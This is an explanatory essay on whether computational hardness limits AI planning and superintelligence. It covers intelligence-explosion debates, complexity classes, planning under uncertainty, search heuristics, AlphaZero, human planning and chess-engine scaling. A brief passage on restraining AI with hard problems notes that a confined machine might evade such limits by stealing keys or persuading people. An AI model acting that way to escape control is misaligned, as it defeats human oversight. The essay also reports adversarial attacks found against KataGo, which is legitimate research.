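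Even if METR is right, a doubling of speed does not show that progress sustains itself, since a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could also double the speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that a system can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. Self-amplification doesn't have to begin at any particular level of ability, and it can end later if research becomes harder.

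Economists and commentators disagree about the future of the loop mostly because they disagree about how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises both sides. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check many of the results, and that in such subjects AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

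A loop could also improve some abilities much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues' basic model treats capability as a single number, but they also consider a model in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms and not much better at anything else. Some gains are also tightly limited. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, using the chip more efficiently can at most double its speed.

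### Surpassing people without an explosion

Machines could far surpass people even if none of these loops sustains itself. As Noahpinion points out, in about three years AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and people don't count this as an intelligence explosion.

Intelligence doesn't have to be unlimited to far exceed the human level. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, MIRI agrees with critics such as Davis that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more of it may not always bring more power, and that progress can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But it sees no reason why a plateau should lie near the human level. People reached the moon despite the many limits of human intelligence, and they are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either.

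Felten makes the same kind of reply to Kelly in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true, because it only has to outperform us. Playing center field takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is better than Felten at all of them. If machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, he expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

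A reader commenting on the post objected that we know and can measure the skills a center fielder needs, but have no such list of skills for intelligence. For most practical purposes, though, a list of the jobs people do may be enough.

MIRI and Felten are right that knowing intelligence has a limit isn't reassuring, but their examples don't show how far it could exceed human ability. People are much more intelligent than chimpanzees, but that doesn't show whether a similar gap above people is possible. A better argument is that the human brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and learn from a single lifetime. It would be a strange coincidence if those restrictions had produced the best mind that physics allows.

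Some limits on performance come from the human brain, and machines can exceed them, but others come from the problem itself and apply to machines too. Computers don't lose track when multiplying long numbers, as people do in their heads, so they can far outperform people at arithmetic. Chess also turned out to allow play well above the human level. But no machine can do better at noughts and crosses than a competent human player, and nobody can average better than half right when calling the toss of a fair coin. Running a company or winning a war probably has something in common with all of these tasks, but neither MIRI nor Felten offers a way to measure how much.

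## How hard is it for any computer to search for a plan?

A planner that compares every possible sequence of actions soon runs out of time. If ten actions are available at each step, there are 10 sequences of one step, 100 of two and 1,000 of three. In general, if b actions are available at each step (a branching factor of b) and each action has only one possible result, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps. When b is 10, a computer that can examine 10¹² sequences can look 12 steps ahead. With a thousand times as much computing power it can look 15 ahead, and with a million times as much, 18.

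Reducing the number of options at each step helps far more. The same budget of 10¹² trajectories covers only 6 steps with a hundred actions to choose from, but 39 steps with two. A planner that could safely ignore eight of its ten options would more than triple its planning horizon.

The number of trajectories can also greatly exaggerate the difficulty. Someone who walks 20 blocks through a city laid out as a grid, choosing one of four directions at each corner, has about 1.1 trillion possible routes but can end up at only 441 corners. A planner that records the best way to reach each corner doesn't have to examine the routes one by one. The difficulty of planning depends on how many states the world can be in and what the planner knows about them, so a large bᵈ alone doesn't show that planning is hard.

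### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, usually for the hardest instances of each size. A method that takes n³ steps on a problem of size n needs a million steps when n is 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and adding one to n doubles the work. The first method takes *polynomial* time, because n is raised to a fixed power, and the second takes *exponential* time. Computer scientists generally treat polynomial time as efficient, although a method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be too slow to use.

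They sort problems into classes, and three of these come up constantly in work on planning:

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as finding the shortest route between two stations on a map.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Can a salesman visit 50 cities and return home within 3,000 miles? Anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour, but there are about 3 × 10⁶² possible tours.
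- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This allows a great deal of time, because a computer can reuse its memory. A counter with only 100 bits can run through about 10³⁰ values.

A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Most experts believe the three classes are different, but nobody has proved P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE.

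### Planning with facts and actions

STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes the world as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a simple version in which the planner knows every fact and nothing happens by chance. The planner only has to decide whether some sequence of actions leads to the goal.

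In one of Bylander's examples, three blocks are on a table, with C on A and B by itself. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Bylander's description of this puzzle needs 12 facts, such as "C is on A", and 18 actions. With ten blocks, it needs 110 facts and 900 actions.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a planner can search for a plan without much memory. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so a plan of 2ⁿ steps or more must repeat a state. The planner can cut out the loop, so it needs to consider only plans of fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find one, it can guess a halfway state, then a halfway state for each half, and so on. With 30 facts, a plan might take a billion steps, but 30 rounds of halving are enough, so the planner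 has to remember only about 30 states at a time. The method is very slow because the planner may have to try every possible halfway state at every stage.

Bylander showed that the problem is also hard for PSPACE by translating the workings of a computer into planning problems. The facts describe what is in the computer's memory, and the actions carry out its program one step at a time. A planner that could quickly solve every such problem could therefore quickly solve anything in PSPACE. The problem remains hard for PSPACE even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

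Some plans are also very long, even when they are easy to find. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, however intelligent the player is. A child can learn the rule for choosing the next move, but moving 64 discs at one move a second would take about 585 billion years.

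Bylander also found conditions that make planning easier. If actions never make a fact false, no plan needs more steps than there are facts, and the problem becomes NP-complete. The problem is in P if each action changes only one fact and its preconditions require only that certain facts be true. A slightly modified version of the blocks puzzle meets this condition, and one can always solve it by putting every block on the table and building the stacks from the bottom up. Finding the *shortest* plan may be hard even when finding a workable one is easy. According to earlier work that Bylander cites, finding the shortest solution to a blocks puzzle is NP-hard.

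Bylander concluded from this that intractable computations cannot explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for them. People make plans, so they must be solving easier problems than the general one or using methods that sometimes fail. He expected researchers to find many efficient methods, each for a special kind of planning problem. This resembles LeCun's case for specialised AI, although Bylander imagined that a general-purpose planner would provide the framework for the special methods.

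### Chance and missing information

In a *Markov decision process*, an action can have several possible results with known probabilities, and the planner tries to collect as much reward as it can. A fixed list of actions is no longer enough, so the planner needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. For example, a traveller who has to change trains needs a policy that covers what to do if the first train is late.

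A computer can find the best policy by working backwards. It first works out the best action in each state when only one step remains, then uses the results to work out the best action when two steps remain, and so on. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of actions, but the computer has to consider at most 500 million combinations of step, state, action and next state, which is little work for a modern computer.

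The time this takes is polynomial in the number of states. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is complete for P, so highly parallel computers probably can't solve it very quickly. Extra processors can share some of the work, but a long chain of calculations, each depending on the last, seems unavoidable. Parallel computers can solve the problem very fast when no chance is involved.

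The number of states can be enormous. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world give about a million states, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Richard Bellman called this growth the "curse of dimensionality". A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can therefore take exponential time in the number of facts. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that for some very compact descriptions of a system, no method can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

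The planner may also not know which state it is in. Suppose the traveller is on an underground train with no signs and has to guess the station from muffled announcements. The best action may then depend on everything the traveller has heard so far. If each step brings one of two possible announcements, there are about a billion possible histories after 30 steps, and a complete plan has to cover all of them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that planning with partial observation over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that even after unlimited calculation in advance, a planner most likely couldn't store the results in a form that let it choose the best actions quickly during the journey.

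If the traveller observes nothing, the problem is only NP-complete. The traveller can't react to anything, so the plan is a single list of actions, and a computer can quickly check how well the list does on average. Giving the traveller a little information allows better plans but makes the best one harder to find.

Without a deadline, the problem can even be *undecidable*, which means that no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for several problems, including deciding whether any plan has a probability of success above a given threshold. Their result requires an infinite or indefinite horizon and a planner with only probabilistic information about the state. With a fixed deadline and finitely many actions and observations,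 a computer could in principle compare all the plans.

The difficulty of planning also depends on how plans are judged. *Complexity of Conditional Planning* attributes the undecidability to judging plans by expected reward over an infinite horizon, and instead considers other aims, such as never leaving a set of desirable states or repeatedly returning to a goal.

### Moving a jointed body

Planning is hard in ordinary geometry too. John Reif proved in 1979 that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a jointed body can get from one position to another among obstacles. His proof uses a body with many dangling parts moving through a complicated system of tunnels, which force the parts to move in ways that imitate the steps of a computer (LaValle 2020, *Lower bounds for motion planning*). John Canny later proved that the general problem is also in PSPACE, and therefore PSPACE-complete.

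Simpler-looking problems can be just as hard. In the warehouseman's problem, the planner has to slide rectangular crates into the right places in a rectangular room. This is also PSPACE-hard, as is the video game Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a grid. Uncertainty can make planning even harder. One form of planning for a robot that is unsure of its surroundings is NEXPTIME-hard, and mathematicians have proved that the class NEXPTIME is larger than P.

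LaValle warns against reading too much into such results. Canny's method takes polynomial time if the number of independent ways in which the bodies can move has a fixed limit, and that limit can be as high as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Formally, an efficient method therefore exists for every robot that anyone will ever build, but LaValle says this has no practical value. He also points out that researchers can design efficient methods for narrower problems that exclude bizarre obstacles like Reif's tunnels, or accept weaker guarantees. Reif's result therefore doesn't mean that a robot can't plan how to reach into a cupboard.

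### Planning with a simulator

A planner might avoid the curse of dimensionality by ignoring most of the states. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) describes a planner that needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state. From the current state, the planner tries each action several times in the simulator. It repeats this from each resulting state until it reaches its planning horizon. It then works backwards, averaging over the results of each action and choosing the action with the best average.

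The amount of computation the planner needs does not depend on the number of states, for much the same reason that a random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The accuracy of an average depends mainly on how many results the planner samples and how much they vary. Kearns and colleagues proved that a planner can make nearly optimal choices using a tree of samples that covers a vanishing fraction of all possible futures.

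But the number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With two actions and ten samples of each, every further step multiplies the work by 20. At that rate, 10¹² calls are enough to look only nine steps ahead, whether the world has a thousand states or 10³⁰. How far the planner needs to look depends on how much it discounts later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, a reward 44 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, and the planner can more or less ignore it. If each step reduces the value by only 1%, the reward has to be 459 steps away before its value falls that far.

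A cleverer planner generally can't avoid an exponential search if it learns about the world only by running the simulator. A combination lock with 12 dials and ten digits on each has 10¹² settings, and only one opens it. If wrong settings all look the same, nobody can do better than trying them one after another, which takes half a trillion attempts on average. When there is no limit on the number of states, the number of simulator calls a planner needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to A^H, where A is the number of actions available at each step and H is the number of steps it plans ahead.

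This bound would hold even if P equalled NP, because it counts calls to the simulator rather than the computing time between them. It assumes that the planner can't look inside the simulator. A planner that can may be able to work out the plan directly from the simulator's code.

Real problems usually give more clues than a combination lock. Beginners at chess learn to count 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Suppose a weighted sum of this kind gave the exact value of every position, assuming the best possible play from then on. A planner that knew the weights could choose the move leading to the best position. If it knew only which five features to count, it could calculate the weights from the values of five suitable positions. But to learn the value of a position, the planner has to know how the game goes with the best play, which is what it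 was trying to work out.

Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved that planning can take exponentially many calls to the simulator even with such helpful features. The result holds when the value of every action is a weighted sum of d known features, and even when every action has a predictable effect on the state, although the rewards may be random. It also covers planners that may fall short of the best possible total reward by a certain amount. The number of calls grows at least as fast as

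2^(c × m), where m is the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2)

and c is a constant. The number of actions must be at least m.

The bound rises slowly at first. With 10,000 features and a horizon of 100 steps, m is 10, and if c were 1 the planner would need at least 1,024 calls, which a computer can easily make. With 100 million features and 10,000 steps, m is 100 and the bound is about 10³⁰ calls. The bound therefore gives reason to expect trouble only with very large problems.

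The right kind of knowledge about a problem can remove the need for exponentially many calls, but knowledge that looks almost as good may not. Weisz and colleagues show that if the number of actions stays fixed, a planner often needs only polynomially many calls, although the exponent can grow with the number of actions. Their bound is based on (dH/δ)^A, where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps, δ is the permitted loss of reward and A is the number of actions. With 100 features, 100 steps and δ = 0.1, this is 10¹⁰ for two actions and 10⁵⁰ for ten. If the rewards and the effects of actions are completely predictable, a method found by other researchers needs only polynomially many calls for any number of actions.

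### A planner that never makes mistakes

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved a different kind of limit, which also doesn't depend on P differing from NP. Their theorem concerns AI systems that may answer "don't know", and it uses three strict definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct.
- People *trust* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
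- It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a person can prove the solution.

No system can have all three properties, even if its only job is planning.

The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. For any accurate system A, we can write a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself will run forever. The program stops if A outputs "yes" and runs forever otherwise. "Yes" would be false because the program would then stop, and "no" would be false because it would then run forever. So A has to output "don't know", and the program runs forever. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can therefore be certain that the program never stops.

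Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a planning problem by treating each configuration of the program as a state and each step as a move. The goal is a state in which the program has stopped. No plan can reach it, and people who trust A have a short proof of this, but A can only answer "don't know". In a version with a finite number of states, A would need almost as long to find the answer as it would to search through all of them.

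The result is correct, but it reveals little about how well machines can plan. The puzzle refers to the system that has to solve it, and similar puzzles exist for people. If you ask Alice whether she will answer "no" to this question, she can't give a correct yes-or-no answer, although an onlooker can easily see whether she said "no". A different AI system could solve the puzzle about A, but it would face a puzzle of its own, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, so improving the system never removes the problem entirely.

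Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they do not claim that people reason better than machines. Their definition of human-level reasoning is extremely demanding, because a single failure of this kind disqualifies a system. The theorem doesn't apply to planners that are occasionally wrong, which includes every human planner. They extend a similar result to systems that give roughly correct probabilities, but again by constructing a special program for each system.

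### Does hardness limit superintelligence?

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, thinks debates about superintelligence should begin with results like these. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because the word has no precise meaning. Hardness does have a precise meaning, and it is a property of the problem, so it limits every possible method of solving that problem, however clever the solver. His examples of hard problems include finding the travelling salesman's tour and packing a bag with the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.

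Adams proposes that people who want to restrain AI should base the obstacles on hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design a cipher. Even if nobody does this, he expects a superintelligence to run into hard problems everywhere, as people do. He concludes that worries about such a machine don't justify extreme measures, such as banning whole areas of AI research, because they are too difficult to test.

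Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, had made a related argument ten years earlier in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He wrote that even exponential improvements in computing are "no match for computational complexity". If computing power doubles every year and a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, the largest n that a computer can handle in a given time rises by only one a year. If the problem takes n! steps (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), raising n from 100 to 101 takes almost seven years. Walsh used this as one of several arguments against a runaway intelligence explosion, though he still expected machines to become more intelligent than people.

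Adams overstates the contrast between the two words. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence mathematically, and they and others have proved theorems about it, although their measure depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. But Adams is right that a claim about all possible solvers is much stronger than an intuition about what a brilliant mind could do. Complexity theory gives good reason to think that a superintelligence that always finds the best plan in any situation is impossible.

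Hardness results give much less reason to think that a machine can't find very good plans, because they usually concern the worst cases, and the cases that matter in practice may be easier. Bylander noted that NP-complete problems seem to be hard only within narrow ranges, and he had shown elsewhere that an efficient method can solve most random planning problems of certain kinds. Walsh acknowledged that much of AI consists of using heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case.

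Most of the results also concern exact answers or guarantees. For the packing problem, a computer can guarantee a bag worth at least 99% of the maximum in polynomial time. For the salesman problem, it can guarantee a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest if the direct road between two cities is never longer than a detour. Without that condition, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest unless P equals NP. So Walsh is right that some problems are hard even to approximate, but problems that are equally hard to solve exactly can differ greatly in how hard they are to approximate.

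Adams admits that nobody has proved that P differs from NP, though he says all serious researchers on the question believe it does. The lack of a proof is probably the least important weakness in his argument. Even a proof that P equals NP wouldn't necessarily make planning easy, since PSPACE might still be larger than P, and the limits on planners that use a simulator would remain.

Cryptography is a less convenient model than he suggests. A cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key, and the assumption that P differs from NP doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns only the hardest cases. Some widely used ciphers rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, but Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor them efficiently. An intruder can also avoid the hard problem by stealing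 the key or persuading someone to hand it over. Similarly, a machine confined by a hard problem might look for a plan that doesn't require solving it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen has replied to arguments from complexity partly by pointing out that hard problems also limit the people who would compete with the machine or try to control it. A machine with a thousand times as much computing power as its opponent may see only three steps further ahead, but that can be enough to win. A delivery company can't be sure of finding the shortest route through 50 cities, but it only needs shorter routes than its rivals to undercut them.

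## How do planners avoid searching everything?

A driver going from London to Edinburgh doesn't consider the roads into Cornwall, because driving away from your destination rarely gets you there sooner. Every practical planner ignores most of the possible plans in a similar way, and it can do so safely only if the problem has some regularity like this to rely on.

Route-finding programs use a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how promising a state is. A*, a widely used method, adds the length of the route so far to the straight-line distance still to go, and always extends the route with the lowest total. Because no road is shorter than a straight line, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. How much searching this avoids depends on how close the estimate is to the real distance. In a maze, a square next to the exit may be a thousand steps from it, so A* may explore most of the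 maze before it finds the exit.

Chess programs need a heuristic because they can't search to the end of the game. Traditional heuristics add up points for the pieces, the safety of the king and so on. In *minimax* search, the program looks several half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. The scores are reliable only in quiet positions. If the program stops just after its queen has taken a pawn, it counts the pawn as a gain even if the opponent can take the queen next. Stockfish, a leading chess program, therefore follows captures and checks until the position is quiet (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

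### Pruning

Suppose a chess player has found a move that guarantees a score of at least 3. The player then considers a second move and sees that one of the opponent's replies limits the score to at most 1. The second move is worse whatever the other replies lead to, so the player can ignore them. *Alpha-beta pruning* applies this reasoning throughout the search and gives the same answer as a full search.

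If every position has 30 moves and the program always looks at the best one first, a search eight half-moves deep examines about 1.6 million final positions instead of 656 billion. With the worst possible ordering, the program examines all 656 billion. Programs use shallow searches to choose the order for deeper ones, which works because a move that looks good in a search six half-moves deep usually still looks good at seven.

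Other kinds of pruning can go wrong. For example, a program may abandon a line if one side would be doing very well there even after giving up a turn. This assumes that moving is better than passing, which is nearly always true. It fails in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes the player's position worse, so programs use simple rules to recognise positions where zugzwang is likely.

Stockfish's developers say that at high depths, each extra half-move multiplies its work by only about 1.5, although a player usually has 20 to 40 moves to choose from. At that rate, it can look 50 half-moves ahead by examining about 640 million positions, whereas a full search with 30 moves per turn would need to examine about 10⁷⁴. However, Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a full search would find.

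### Learning what to search

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind to play chess, shogi and Go, learned its heuristics by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move (the *policy*) and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win (the *value*). To choose a move, AlphaZero runs many simulations in a *Monte Carlo tree search*:

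1. From the current position, it follows moves that have a high average value so far, that the policy favours and that it has not tried often.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value.
3. It includes this estimate in the averages of all the moves that led there.

After searching, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. In training, it ran 800 simulations per move over 44 million games of chess. Its neural network learned to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better choices to learn from.

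In a 100-game match, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, but AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. Stockfish has since added a small neural network while keeping alpha-beta search, and the Stockfish project reports that the program consistently wins computer chess championships. The quality of a program's estimates therefore seems to matter more than which of the two search methods it uses.

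Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because many of the network's errors cancel out, whereas minimax passes the biggest errors up to the final decision. But averaging can overrate a move that loses to a single reply. If 29 of an opponent's 30 replies lose and one wins, a plain average rates your move at 28/30, or 0.93, when its true value is −1. AlphaZero's search gradually concentrates on the winning reply, but this can take a long time if the policy gives that reply a very low probability.

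Learned estimates can also fail in positions unlike those in training. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that works much like AlphaZero. Their program won over 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to neglect a large ring of stones until it was too late to save them. A strong amateur learned the tactic and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a similar program.

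### Dividing the plan into parts

Choosing among ten options at each of 20 steps gives 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion a second would need over 3,000 years to check them all. But if the plan is for a party, it might have four independent parts of five steps each: booking a hall, hiring a band, sending invitations and ordering food. The planner can then search each part separately. Each has 10⁵ possibilities, so there are only 4 × 10⁵ to check, which would take the same computer less than a thousandth of a second.

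The saving shrinks if the parts affect one another. If the choice of band affects which halls are suitable, the planner may have to consider those two parts together, which means 10¹⁰ combinations. If each of the four parts can affect all the others, the planner may have to consider all 10²⁰ combinations.

The planner also has to know the subgoals. Suppose the four parts are stages of a journey, and each of the first three could plausibly end at any of 1,000 places. The planner searches the first stage once and each later stage from 1,000 starting points. That makes 3,001 searches of 10⁵ trajectories each, or about 3 × 10⁸ in total, which is still easy. But if every sequence of steps leads to a different place, and any of those places might be the right one, the total is again 10²⁰.

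A planner that takes subgoals one at a time can go wrong. In Bylander's blocks puzzle, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that first gets A onto B has to take A off again before it can move B. A planner that starts by putting B on C buries A under both.

### Accepting a good plan, or part of one

If one plan in a thousand is good enough, a planner that tries plans at random will find a good one after about 1,000 attempts on average, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 3,000. The total number of plans makes no difference. Random search therefore works well when good plans are common, but hardly at all when only one of a great many plans is good.

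Planners can start with a mediocre delivery route and keep making small improvements. Delivery routes suit this method because a route with two neighbouring stops in the wrong order is usually only slightly too long. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible by 2007. Removing the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing.

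A planner can also plan a short way ahead, take the first step, see what happens and plan again. For the traveller guessing stations from announcements, a complete 30-step plan had to cover about a billion histories. A traveller who looks only five steps ahead considers 32 histories each time, or 960 over the 30 steps.

Replanning works if the planner can see what has happened and can correct its mistakes. A hiker who takes the wrong path can usually turn back, but one who slides down onto a ledge may be stuck, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead can't see a dead end at the sixth. Replanning also helps little if the planner has to commit before learning anything useful, like a shop that orders its Christmas stock in July.

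### How people plan

People have much less computation available, so they depend even more on shortcuts. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from recordings of brain activity, which suggests that people simulate the future at two speeds. The faster process takes 40 to 200 milliseconds a step. The slower one, which is probably closer to conscious planning, takes about 800 milliseconds, so a person could imagine about 75 states in a minute.

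People combine planning with habit. In a common experiment, the first of two choices usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. Participants partly work out where the first choice is likely to lead and partly repeat whatever led to a reward last time. In one model of this behaviour, people plan a few steps ahead and then use habit to judge how good the resulting state is, much as a chess program scores a position when it stops searching.

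People also prune, divide tasks into subtasks and leave out details that don't affect the decision. In one task, participants dropped branches that looked unpromising, even though the best routes included large losses that led to larger gains. In another task, participants traced the most rewarding path through a field of scrolling disks. They preferred to look less far ahead or replan less often than to calculate less precisely.

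Some of the best evidence comes from 4-in-a-row, a version of noughts and crosses played on a 4-by-9 board, with about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions. One model predicts people's moves well. It searches the most promising moves first, prunes poor ones and sometimes overlooks features of the board. Experts search deeper than novices and overlook less. People also seem to choose sensibly when to think. In 12.5 million online chess games, players spent more time on positions where further search was more useful, and this tendency was greater among stronger players.

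Kuperwajs and colleagues report that psychologists still disagree about whether chess experts are strong mainly because they search more deeply or because they recognise more patterns. Nobody has a model that explains step by step how people plan in chess.

### What extra search buys in games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how compute affects playing strength in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Until a model came close to perfect play, ten times as much training compute raised its Elo rating by about 500 points. A model with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the games.

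A simple lottery would give the same result. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones wondered whether Hex players are in effect drawing from a pool of strategies, but thought the match might be a coincidence. Each increase in the board's side length also multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so larger boards became exponentially harder despite steady gains on any one board.

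Jones also measured how far training can replace *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses while playing. On the 9 × 9 board, a model given ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. He was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, because he had thought of training as much more demanding than search. His explanation was that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. Extra training makes more sense for someone who will play many games, because it is done only once.

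*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in Elo with each tenfold increase in compute means that playing strength grows as a power of compute. Jones's gain of 500 points per tenfold increase multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 18.

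Returns to extra thinking time diminish more clearly in chess. According to *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, eight times as much thinking time added about 390 Elo points when the base time was ten seconds for the whole game, but only 218 when it was a minute. The gain shrinks partly because strong programs draw so often.

Better software gains more from extra time. Stockfish 14 (2021) needed about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17 (2024) in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in one-minute games.

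### How far machines are ahead of people

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated over 100 million positions a second. At three minutes a move, that is at least 18 billion positions per move. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the chess engine Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to reach the level of a top human player, and fewer than 1,000 to beat a good club player.

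Stockfish's developers say the gap between the program and people "can hardly be measured", because measuring it would require a person to get at least a handful of wins and draws against it. To make games competitive, programs now start with fewer pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, has special versions for this. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them, describes the results in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). He also reports two matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

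| Leela's handicap | Type of game | Opponents | Points, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, up to international master | 22–9 |
| A queen for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Xiong, an elite grandmaster, was the only player to win the queen-for-knight challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. But people do much better when they have longer to think. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, an international master rated about 2400 would break even against Leela without a rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 against Leela without a knight.

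Leela wins these games by creating complications until the person makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, no player who started a rook ahead beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97%. A perfect opponent would almost certainly win every time, so the results show how large a disadvantage better planning can overcome against people, and that it can't overcome every disadvantage.

Chess skill seems to have a ceiling, far above the best human players, and the best programs may be close to it. Top programs of similar strength now draw nearly all their games against each other from balanced openings. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points on its predecessor, but developers have to choose unbalanced openings to see much difference between programs.

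### Gwern's reply to the argument from complexity

Gwern lays out the argument that hard problems will keep AI from becoming powerful, and he thinks nearly every step in it is weak. According to the argument, most important tasks are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving these brings only slightly larger rewards, which never amount to much.

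He argues that planners can get round worst-case results by using approximations, taking chances or changing the problem. A warehouse owner, for example, can put markings on the floor instead of building a robot that navigates as well as a person.

Complexity classes also leave out *constant factors*, such as hardware speed. Two planners may face the same exponential growth while one works a million times faster. With ten options at each step, the faster planner can search only six steps further in the same time. If pruning has cut the effective number of options to 1.5, as in Stockfish, it can search 34 steps further. Constant factors therefore matter most when good heuristics have already slowed the growth.

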